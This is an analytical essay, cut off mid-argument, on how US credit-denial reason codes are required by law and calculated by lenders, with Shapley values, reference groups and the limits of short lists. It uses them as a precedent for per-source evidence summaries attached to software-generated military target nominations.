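# Reason Codes in US Credit Denials as a Precedent for Per-Source Evidence Summaries in Military Target Nominations

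## What the law requires when credit is refused, and what a target nomination is

When a lender in the United States refuses someone credit, it must give that person the main reasons. Congress created this duty in 1976, when lenders were moving from loan officers' judgement to scoring models, and it applies to decisions made either way. When a model makes the decision, the lender's software works out the reasons from the score and prints them as reason codes. These are short standard phrases, often numbered, each naming one factor that lowered the score. American lenders have been explaining automated decisions for about fifty years, probably longer than any other industry.

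Some armed forces face a newer version of the same problem because they use software that merges intelligence from many sources and proposes people, objects or places to attack. A rule could require every proposal to include a summary of what each source contributed, so that the people who check it understand what they are approving. Armed forces publish little about how well these checks work, so credit is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether the rule would help. How well that evidence applies to targeting depends on details of credit law, including who receives the reasons and what the reasons must contain.

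### Who must tell whom, and by when

Two federal statutes apply when a lender refuses credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The 1976 amendments added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs credit bureaus and the lenders who use their reports.

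The duty applies when a lender takes "adverse action", which means refusing credit or unfavourably changing credit the person already has. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets the time limits. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give notice within 30 days of taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account, and within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not take up. An informal enquiry can also count as an application. If someone asks whether they would qualify for a mortgage, and the lender looks at their record and says no, the lender has refused credit and must give them a notice.

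An adverse action notice to a consumer must be in writing. It must give the decision, the lender's name and address, a short paragraph on the ban on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The lender must also either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days and receive an answer within 30 days of the request. An applicant who is told only of this right and doesn't use it in time never learns the reasons.

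Business applicants have weaker rights to notice than consumers. If a firm had revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year, the lender may give its decision orally and may disclose the right to reasons when the firm applies. A larger firm gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give all the required notices orally.

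The FCRA applies when the lender relied on information from outside the application and its own files, usually a credit bureau's report. It protects only consumers, but it also covers decisions on jobs and insurance, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* points out. The lender must disclose that it used the report, name the bureau, and tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

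The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, states that disclosing those key factors does not satisfy the ECOA, although they resemble the reasons it requires. The key factors explain the bureau's score, while the ECOA requires the lender's "principal reasons", the legal term for the main factors behind the adverse action. An applicant might have a mediocre score because of high card balances but be refused because of a low income, which bureau scores do not measure.

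### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score". One or the other is true of nearly every refusal, so the applicant learns nothing from it. "Incomplete application" is also not an acceptable reason if the lender had enough information to decide and did decide.

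The remaining rules come from the official interpretation. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if its link to repayment is obscure. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short".

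That last concession matters because a notice that gives only the factor's name leaves applicants to work out how it counted against them. Most people can guess this for length of residence, but far fewer could guess whether "number of accounts" means they have too many or too few.

Leaving out no principal reason can also conflict with stopping at about four. A traditional scorecard, which adds up points for perhaps a dozen characteristics, seldom creates this conflict. A model with hundreds of inputs might, since thirty of them can each lower the score slightly. Regulation B has no numerical test for "principal", and the CFPB accepts several methods of picking the factors, most of which compare the applicant's points with those of other applicants.

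Many lenders combine a model with a human decision, and the rules for this combination are the closest to military practice. If a loan officer decides alone, the reasons must be factors the officer actually reviewed. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score is too close to decide the application and the officer refuses it after a further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If an automatic rule decided the case, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must give that rule as the reason. If a broker sends one notice for several lenders, it must make clear which reasons belong to which lender.

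Together, these rules require the stated reasons to be faithful, meaning that they accurately report how the decision-maker, human or model, reached the result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret both the text of the regulation and the purposes of the legislation this way. They also show that researchers have no single test for faithfulness. One common test keeps only the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the model still supports the same output. Another removes those factors and checks how much that support drops. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. When a lender checks its reason codes, the result therefore depends partly on which test it chooses.

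A reason can be faithful to the model's decision and still be based on an error. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, a model may mark an applicant down for a stranger's missed payments. "Delinquent credit obligations" is then a faithful reason for the refusal, even though the missed payments were not the applicant's.

### What Congress wanted the reasons to do

The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives three purposes for requiring lenders to explain refusals. First, the senators thought lenders would be deterred from discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. They also expected "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit", because rejected applicants would learn where their credit standing was weak. Finally, they thought that if a lender had acted on wrong or incomplete information,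 an applicant who knew the reasons could correct the mistake.

Reason codes could serve one of these purposes and fail at another, and judging each takes quite different evidence. Deterrence works on the lender, and could in principle succeed even if hardly anyone read the notices, as long as lenders believed that someone might. Education fails unless applicants read and understand the reasons, and it is worth much more if they also find recourse, a change they could make that would reverse the decision. Correction depends on reasons specific enough for the applicant to notice a possible error, and on access to the underlying data, which the FCRA supports by giving applicants the right to see and dispute the bureau's file.

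The senators' examples of useful reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overextended finances. Each shows the direction in which the factor counted against the applicant. The official interpretation requires less than the Senate had in mind, because it accepts "length of residence" without a direction.

Congress wanted the stated reasons to restrain lenders and inform applicants. It did not design them to help loan officers judge whether a model's output is right. This gap is more important for the military comparison, because a summary attached to a target nomination would mainly serve to help a professional make that judgment.

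### The law at the end of 2026

Machine-learning models make the old rules harder to comply with, because complicated relationships among many inputs are difficult to reduce to a few phrases. In its first guidance on the problem, a blog post summarised in Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB stressed the flexibility lenders already had. They could name a factor without explaining its connection to creditworthiness, and they could write their own reasons if none on the sample forms were suitable.

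The CFPB took a stricter position in two later circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that the duty applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms, and that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying that its own model is opaque. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which concerned the sample forms, it said that a lender may not tick the nearest box when that box does not match the real reason.

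On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of unrelated guidance documents, in a single notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general grounds and no argument against either circular in particular. It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no reliance on the old documents that would justify keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that in the meantime it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Because the circulars only interpreted the law, a lender with an opaque model still owes specific and accurate reasons, but the CFPB is now less likely to act if the lender fails to give them.

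Then came a final rule amending Regulation B itself (91 Fed. Reg. 21620), which the CFPB issued on 22 April 2026 and which took effect on 21 July. According to the agency's own summary, in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule did three things:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it fell harder on a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
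- It restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a note by Congress's audit office, lists the same subjects, and the notice duty is not among them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, agrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* names adverse action notices among the provisions left untouched.

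The rule probably weakens the notices indirectly, though. Suppose a lender keeps refusing members of one ethnic group for "length of residence". Before the rule, that pattern could have supported a claim under Regulation B without proof of intent, unless the lender showed a legitimate business need. The CFPB now recognises such a claim only if the lender meant to treat the group differently, for instance by choosing the factor as a proxy for ethnicity. Claims based on effects are still possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. For other credit, a federal regulator can now do less with the same stated reasons, which somewhat weakens the deterrent the Senate intended.

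Courts may yet undo the rule. NCLC describes a suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance in the District of Columbia. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a second followed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, brought by the National Urban League and an association of community developers. A less noticed CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 affects outside supervision more directly. It dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Outsiders could have used those data to compare stated reasons across lenders.

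In Colorado, by contrast, the governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions on lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to find out more, including the name of the system and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. On request, the person gets instructions for obtaining that data and correcting errors in it, and a human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

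Colorado's act lets companies withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are withholding something. It is therefore narrower than the duty described in Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), which is to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. The right to correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can fix a wrong income figure but cannot demand a different score. A lender's federal notice satisfies the act only if it also meets Colorado's requirements, so a bare list of reason codes will often fall short. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state has now adopted detailed rules, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

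The Colorado act matters for the military comparison because it requires disclosure of data sources and defines meaningful human review. An applicant learns from a reason code which factor counted but not where the information came from. Colorado adds the origin of the data, though not how much each source weighed. The act requires the reviewer to be a trained person with authority to override the decision, who looks at the available primary evidence and does not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the principal factors behind it. Federal credit law has no comparable description of what a reviewer should do. With a few words changed, Colorado's definition would describe what people want from someone checking a proposed target.

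### What a target nomination is

A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place, submitted for human review. An analyst can write one by hand, or data-fusion software can generate one in a process similar to scoring a loan application. The software takes in intercepted calls, drone and satellite imagery, informants' reports and other material, matches items that seem to concern the same person or place, and calculates a score. When the score reaches a cutoff, the software issues a nomination.

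The reviewer is the analyst, lawyer or commander who must then accept, reject or question the nomination. The reviewer first decides whether the evidence shows that the target matches its description in the nomination, and this is the part of the review that concerns the software. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target matches. The review also involves legal and moral judgement about the attack itself, above all about the harm it would do to civilians.

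A per-source evidence summary is a list, attached to the nomination, of what each intelligence source reported and how much it counted. Suppose the software nominates a house as a weapons store, with a score of 0.86 against a cutoff of 0.80, and that the score is, for simplicity, a plain sum. Every building in the area starts at 0.15. Drone video of men unloading crates at night adds 0.31, an intercepted call about a delivery to that street adds 0.22, and an informant who named the house adds 0.18. The reviewer can see that without the informant the score would drop to 0.68, below the cutoff. That gives the reviewer a particular reason, which the total alone would not, to ask how reliable the informant is.

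Now suppose the man on the intercepted call was repeating what the informant had told him. Both reports then come from a single observation, and if the software had counted it only once, the score would not have passed the cutoff. The summary still shows two sources with two contributions. This is faithful to the calculation, because the software did count both, but a reviewer could easily end up more confident than before.

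A nomination summary would differ greatly from a credit notice. A reason code explains why a score was too low, while a nomination summary would explain why one was high enough. The credit notice usually follows the decision, and the summary would precede it. The most important difference is what the reader knows. A refused applicant who reads that they missed a payment knows whether they did. The reviewer knows little about the target beyond what the sources report, and the target, the one person who could spot a mistake, is not notified.

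Stated reasons might inform three audiences, and the evidence differs for each. The first is the person affected, who is the applicant in credit and, in war, someone who is targeted or lives nearby. The second is the professional who reviews the case, either a loan officer or a military reviewer. The third is the outside supervisor, which is a bank regulator or court in credit and perhaps an inspector general or legislative committee on the military side. Credit law serves the applicant first. It also helps supervisors, because lenders must keep application records for 25 months (generally 12 for business credit), but it gives the loan officer nothing. A per-source summary would serve the reviewer first, and a supervisor only if somebody preserved it. The person affected would hardly ever see one. Studies of professionals who check scored cases are therefore the closest match to the military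 question, and studies of borrowers are the furthest from it.

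## How reason codes are calculated from a score

A scorecard adds up the points an applicant receives for each factor. To find which factors lowered the score most, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from a reference value. That value can come from a perfect record, the average applicant or people who only just qualified, and the choice can change which reason comes first on the notice.

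### From a credit record to a ranked list

To build a scorecard, a lender picks characteristics that separate past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and divides each characteristic into bands. Scorecards usually include utilization, the share of their credit limits that people are using. Suppose 30% of past defaulters were using 80 to 90% of their limits, compared with 10% of those who repaid. That band is three times as common among defaulters, and the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.1, is the band's "weight of evidence". A regression then gives each characteristic a coefficient that accounts for the other characteristics. The lender multiplies the coefficient by each band's weight of evidence and rescales the result so that higher is better, which gives the band's points.

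*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that scorecards are rigid. Utilization of 85% gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. This makes scorecards somewhat less accurate but easy to explain, because the points for one characteristic never depend on the rest of the record.

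Take an invented scorecard with four characteristics and a cutoff of 260. An applicant gets 90 points for payment history, 60 for utilization, 40 for file age (how long they have had credit) and 30 for inquiries (how many lenders have recently checked their report). The total is 220, so the lender refuses. To find the reasons, its software subtracts the applicant's points on each characteristic from a benchmark and ranks the shortfalls. Here are the results for three possible benchmarks:

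| Characteristic | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from the average of all applicants | Shortfall from the average of those just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 − 90 = 60 | 125 − 90 = 35 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Utilization | 110 − 60 = 50 | 75 − 60 = 15 | 85 − 60 = 25 |
| File age | 110 − 40 = 70 | 70 − 40 = 30 | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| Inquiries | 50 − 30 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 38 − 30 = 8 |
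| Total | 420 − 220 = 200 | 310 − 220 = 90 | 268 − 220 = 48 |

The top reason is file age when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, payment history when they are compared with those of all applicants, and utilization when they are compared with those of applicants who only just passed. File age ranks last in the third comparison because applicants who only just passed average 45 points for it and this applicant has 40. A short credit history therefore hardly distinguishes this applicant from people who got the loan.

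A real scorecard has more than four characteristics, so the benchmark determines which ones appear in a notice with four reasons, as well as their order. With only four characteristics, the notice would name them all, and the benchmark would affect only their order.

### Which benchmark lenders use

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B gives two of these comparisons as examples, the one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the one with all applicants. It does not mention the comparison with the maximum. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example.

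The industry uses the maximum anyway. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax, calls "points below maximum" an industry standard. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), by FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, says only that some lenders use it.

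The companies that develop bureau scores also describe their codes in a way consistent with measuring lost points from the maximum. According to VantageScore's *You may receive negative reason codes, even with a high credit score* (2018), someone who scores 825 out of 850 still gets reason codes, which account for the missing 25 points. FICO, which develops the best-known US credit score, similarly says in *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* on its consumer site, myFICO, that codes on a very high score generally mark characteristics that fell just short of maximum points.

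The maximum has a practical advantage over the near-passers' averages. FinRegLab notes that a lender that raises its cutoff in a recession changes who counts as a near-passer and has to recalculate the averages, while the maximum stays the same. Credit bureaus have an even stronger reason to avoid near-passers. They send codes and scores to lenders with different cutoffs, so they have no single group of near-passers to compare consumers with.

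Whether comparing with the maximum passes the "substantially similar" test probably depends on the scorecard. In the example, this method ranks file age first and payment history second. Comparing with all applicants only swaps those two, so a lender could fairly call the results similar. The list based on near-passers looks quite different from both. But the test can't be very strict, since the CFPB's own two example methods can disagree about the leading reason.

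McBurnett and colleagues argue that comparing a consumer with the maximum score gives clearer explanations, but their argument isn't very convincing. Suppose a consumer scores 600 on a scale of 300 to 850, and the average is 675. Compared with the average, some of the consumer's characteristics add points and others subtract them, for a net loss of 75. Compared with the maximum, the characteristics in a well-built model only subtract points, 250 in all, and the largest losses are the reasons. But a lender that uses the average can leave out the characteristics that added points. Almost everyone the lender approves also falls short of the maximum, so an applicant may fall far short of it and still get the loan. For someone who wants to know why this application failed, applicants who narrowly passed seem the better comparison. The maximum is more useful to someone who wants to raise their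 score over several years.

### Grouping the inputs and choosing the words

Real models seldom have inputs as distinct as the four in the example. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (Turner and McBurnett, 2019) explains that credit bureaus derive thousands of inputs from the few values that lenders report to them. Many of these inputs overlap because of how they are defined. For example, an account must be 30 days late before it can be 60 days late, so the counts of 30-day and 60-day delinquencies tend to rise together. If the software ranks such inputs separately, each carries only part of the effect of late payment and can rank low. Inputs that overlap little with the rest, such as the age of the oldest account, then rank at the top and look more important than they are.

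Overlapping inputs can also do the opposite and keep other reasons off the notice. FinRegLab works through a contribution breakdown for one refused applicant. The four largest contributions (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) all concern late payments on bank cards or store cards in the last 30 or 90 days. Four other inputs contribute 0.1 each. If the lender prints the top four inputs separately, all four reasons on the notice are about late card payments. If it adds up related inputs first, the four reasons are late card payments (0.7), utilization (0.2, from two measures), high unsecured debt (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

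Lenders therefore draw up a table that assigns each input, with very rare exceptions, to a single reason. Turner and McBurnett would group the inputs using factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying a few underlying quantities behind many correlated inputs. The lenders in FinRegLab's account rely more on judgement. Some look at correlations, but only to start a discussion, and many start from the amount of detail they think customers can use. A broad group can outrank a narrow one simply because it adds up more inputs, so the grouping affects the ranking of the reasons as well as their wording.

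The last step is to turn the group into a phrase from the score developer's numbered list. In FICO scores, code 14 is "length of time accounts have been established". In VantageScore 4.0, code 4 means that balances are too high compared with credit limits and loan amounts, according to *ReasonCode*, VantageScore's public lookup tool. FICO considered the concerns of two federal banking regulators when it wrote its phrases, and it recommends that lenders consult both the company and their lawyers before changing one. The bureau sends the codes with the score and lenders copy them into their letters, so loan officers don't write most of the wording.

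A phrase that gives a direction can be false for some applicants. Models often learn that people who use very little credit are riskier than people who use a moderate amount, so "credit utilization too high" would be false for an applicant who lost points for using very little. The lender can write a phrase for each direction and give each applicant the one that applies. Or it can constrain the model so that higher utilization always counts against applicants, which may make its predictions worse.

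### Models that do not simply add points

Subtracting points works only when the points for each characteristic don't depend on anything else in the file. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one characteristic can depend on another. For example, a late payment may count for more if the applicant is also close to their credit limits, and then neither characteristic has a fixed number of points to subtract.

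Some lenders first worked around this by fitting a simple model that imitated the complicated one and taking the reasons from the imitation. McBurnett and colleagues tested this on a neural network with 30 inputs. They fitted a logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, to the same inputs and compared the two sets of reasons. The top reasons differed in content or order for 95% of consumers, and for one consumer shown in detail, the two lists of four had no reasons in common. Equifax, which ran the test, sells this kind of neural network, so it had an interest in showing that the network needed no imitation. But FinRegLab also rejects such imitations as too inaccurate for adverse action notices.

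Many lenders now use the Shapley value to calculate how much of the gap between an applicant's score and the score of a reference profile to attribute to each input. It averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players.

Another invented model has two inputs, late payments and utilization. It scores an approved reference profile at 280 and a refused applicant at 220, a gap of 60 points. Substituting the applicant's late payments into the reference profile lowers its score by 20 points, to 260. Substituting only the applicant's utilization lowers it by 10 points, to 270. Substituting both lowers it by the full 60 points, to 220.

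Adding late payments first lowers the score by 20 points, and adding utilization then lowers it by another 40. Adding utilization first lowers the score by 10 points, and adding late payments then lowers it by another 50. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages the two results, assigning 35 points to late payments and 25 to utilization, for a total of 60. Separately, the two weaknesses would have lowered the score by only 30 points. The other 30 come from the combination, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

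For a model with *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the points lost when the inputs in the set *S* take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference profile's. The Shapley value of input *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The square bracket is the extra loss when *i* joins the inputs already in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so late payments get ½(20 − 0) + ½(60 − 10) = 35, as before.

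Shapley proved that only this division meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the whole and that an input with no effect gets nothing. The conditions cover only how to divide a gap, so a lender has to choose which gap to divide on other grounds.

### Dividing the gap between a refused and an approved profile

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a procedure for credit refusals at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference profile that its model would approve. It measures the gap between the applicant and this profile in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a borrower defaults to the chance that they don't. It then runs the model on every mixture of the two profiles and averages the changes as in the formula. Ten inputs need 1,024 runs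 and twenty need about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable.

If the model is a plain scorecard, the order makes no difference, and each characteristic's Shapley value is its shortfall from the reference. The three comparisons in the first example therefore use the same method with three different references.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 card customers. Their model, a neural network with ten inputs, refused anyone whose chance of default was above 25%. Their reference profile, with every input at its 75th percentile, had a 1.6% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance, which was 3.24 higher than the reference in log-odds. The age of the applicant's credit accounted for 1.93 of that difference and recent inquiries for 1.01, so those two would have been the main reasons on the notice.

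But this applicant missed approval by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, where the 25% cutoff is −1.10 and the applicant stood at −0.88. The procedure explained a gap about fifteen times as large, most of which separates a borderline applicant from a very safe one. A very safe applicant's credit record may differ from this applicant's in ways that a barely approved applicant's does not. Nair and colleagues discuss other reference points, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but they don't require a particular one. They write that "any reference point will work for our methodology," which is true of the arithmetic.

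The sources disagree about whether to group related inputs before or after calculating their contributions. Nair and colleagues group first, so that all the inputs in a group switch from the reference's values to the applicant's at once, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the same method. FinRegLab describes calculating each input's contribution separately and then adding up the contributions within each group, which it considers valid because Shapley values can be summed. The group totals still add up to the whole gap, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that they generally differ from the values a lender gets by grouping first.

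A second refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example, with an 85.8% chance of default, illustrates the size of the difference. The contributions of the three late-payment inputs sum to 4.55 when calculated separately and come to 4.48 when calculated as a group. With grouping, the contribution of credit age rises from 1.57 to 1.79, although credit age was not grouped with anything. Late payments make by far the largest contribution either way, so the notice would list the same reason first. In a closer case, the first reason could depend on whether the inputs are grouped before or after their contributions are calculated.

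### The same applicant compared with different people

*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) reported that changing the reference point could affect an applicant's explanation as much as the applicant's own profile did. That experiment started from randomly chosen references, so a lender could object that it would never choose so carelessly. Sudjianto and Burakov provide a harder test by comparing two reference groups that a careful lender might choose.

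They simulated credit records, so they knew each applicant's true risk, and sorted the inputs into six groups such as delinquency (late payments), revolving credit (mainly cards) and file age. They trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and had it refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed. One set was chosen at random, and the other contained those whom the model's trees sorted most like the refused applicant.

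Switching from the first reference set to the second changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, even though the model and the applicants' records stayed the same. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the reference set fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. Building the model with either of two rival software packages changed it for about 3 to 6%. In this simulation, the choice of reference set affected the leading reason far more than the accuracy of the model or the software that built it.

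One applicant shows how this happens. This person had an account at least 90 days past due, had last been delinquent a month earlier, and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. These were the results for the three most relevant groups of inputs, in log-odds:

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilization | 53% | 27% |
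| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including three smaller groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random near-passers used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so late payments, not card balances, explained why they passed and the applicant failed. The similar near-passers all had late payments too, so their largest difference from the applicant was in revolving credit. The total gap is nearly the same in both columns.

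Reason codes tend to understate weaknesses that the applicant shares with the comparison group, so using a group of more similar people does not necessarily make the comparison more accurate. If an applicant has a serious delinquency, the reason codes will reflect it less the more closely the group matches the applicant on late payments.

The file-age result shows that a correct reason code can still mislead. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet when the applicant was compared with random near-passers, file age was the second-largest reason for the refusal. The simulation's designers had made young files less risky for people with high utilization, so the model was right to count file age against this applicant. But an applicant who read "length of credit history" on the notice would almost certainly think their history was too short.

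Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was so large, and most applicants would see a smaller one. The 32% also comes from simulated data. They applied their model to real credit records but did not switch reference groups again with those records, so the figure for an actual lender could be higher or lower.

### What "the" reasons are

In the simulated case, the known risk formula shows that neither list was wrong, because both factors made the applicant riskier. Given the rest of the record, the applicant's delinquency raised the log-odds of default by 2.01 and their revolving credit raised them by 1.05. But a notice that puts one of them first without mentioning a comparison group suggests that the model alone produced that order, when it also depended heavily on whom the lender chose to compare the applicant with.

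Once the lender has fixed the model, the grouping and the reference group, those choices fully determine the reasons, so the reasons aren't arbitrary. In the scorecard example, no benchmark makes inquiries the top reason. But a lender that describes a list as "the" reasons for a refusal claims more than the calculation supports. The calculation finds the applicant's largest disadvantages compared with a particular group of people, and Regulation B doesn't require the notice to identify that group. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send the same person different reasons, even though both lists accurately reflect the model.

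This weakens one of the law's firmest rules, that a lender may not leave out any principal reason. Whether a factor is principal depends partly on the reference group, which the lender chooses. A lender that wanted to avoid disclosing a factor could choose a reference group that moves it down the list. None of the sources here reports a lender doing so, but outsiders would find it hard to detect from the notices alone.

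A lender can't settle the matter by testing either. FinRegLab describes a check in which the lender replaces the values behind one of a refused applicant's reasons with those of a randomly chosen top applicant and confirms that the score improves. The lender can then see whether replacing the values behind lower-ranked reasons would have helped more. This is a good way to catch faulty software, but the result depends on which applicants are used for comparison. In the scorecard example, a perfect file age would add 70 points, more than any other single change, so a test against top applicants would confirm file age as the main reason, while the same test against near-passers would confirm utilization.

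A per-source evidence summary for a target nomination involves the same choice. In the earlier example of the suspected weapons store, the drone video added 0.31 to a starting score that was the same for every building in the area. Suppose the software instead compared the house with buildings it had scored just below the cutoff, and most of those also had video of men unloading crates. The video would then add very little, and the informant's report might be listed first. A reviewer can't judge from the 0.31 how unusual the video is without knowing what the software compared the house with.

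## What a short list of reasons leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on a reference group, a notice with four reasons would still leave out most of what a model did with an application. This matters if the four reasons aren't enough for the applicant to see what went wrong and fix it. Researchers have examined whether they are enough, using worked examples and tests on models. The results are fairly discouraging, since even an entirely true list can point the applicant at the wrong problem.

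### What applicants have to assume

Counterfactual explanations, like credit notices, pick out a few factors and withhold the rest. They name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the two and argues that both depend on assumptions that often fail.

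Principal reasons justify a decision, so they should include the factors that counted most, even ones the applicant can't change, whereas counterfactuals give advice, so they favour whatever is easiest to change. A lender that gave only advice could hide that it based its decision mainly on something like race. That would be a serious omission, because an anti-discrimination law requires the notice.

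But Congress also wanted applicants to learn from the reasons, and a short list can leave out what they need to know. Suppose a notice gives income as the reason, and the applicant takes a better-paid job. Their income rises, but their length of employment, which the model also uses, drops to zero, and the lender refuses them again. If they had waited for a raise in their old job, both figures would have risen, and a smaller increase in income would have been enough. The notice didn't mention length of employment, so the applicant had no way of knowing that it mattered.

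An applicant who spends a year acting on the reasons makes other assumptions that are just as easy to miss. One is that the lender won't retrain its model in the meantime. Another is that increasing a favorable factor always helps, yet a model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more. Applicants may also have other goals. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in their current job just to improve their chance of getting credit.

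Barocas and colleagues also object that a lender can't compare income with length of employment without a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard the change is for a given applicant. This objection is weaker against reason codes than against counterfactuals, because points lost are already a common scale, though they measure the effect on the score and not the applicant's effort.

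Their most important point is that lenders have power because they choose what to disclose. For instance, a lender advising an applicant on how to qualify has to pick an interest rate for the applicant to aim at, and it could pick the most profitable one. Lenders have similar discretion over reason codes because they choose the reference group.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that the law should at least make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. They would also explore a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. More ambitious remedies have drawbacks. A lender would need to know much more about the applicant's private life to tailor its advice. If it instead offered many alternative routes to approval, outsiders could use them to reconstruct the model.

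All of this is argument from examples, and it doesn't establish how often real lists mislead. Later work supplies sharper examples and some measurements.

### Factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues describe an accurate list of reasons that omits the most useful one. A short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilization get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

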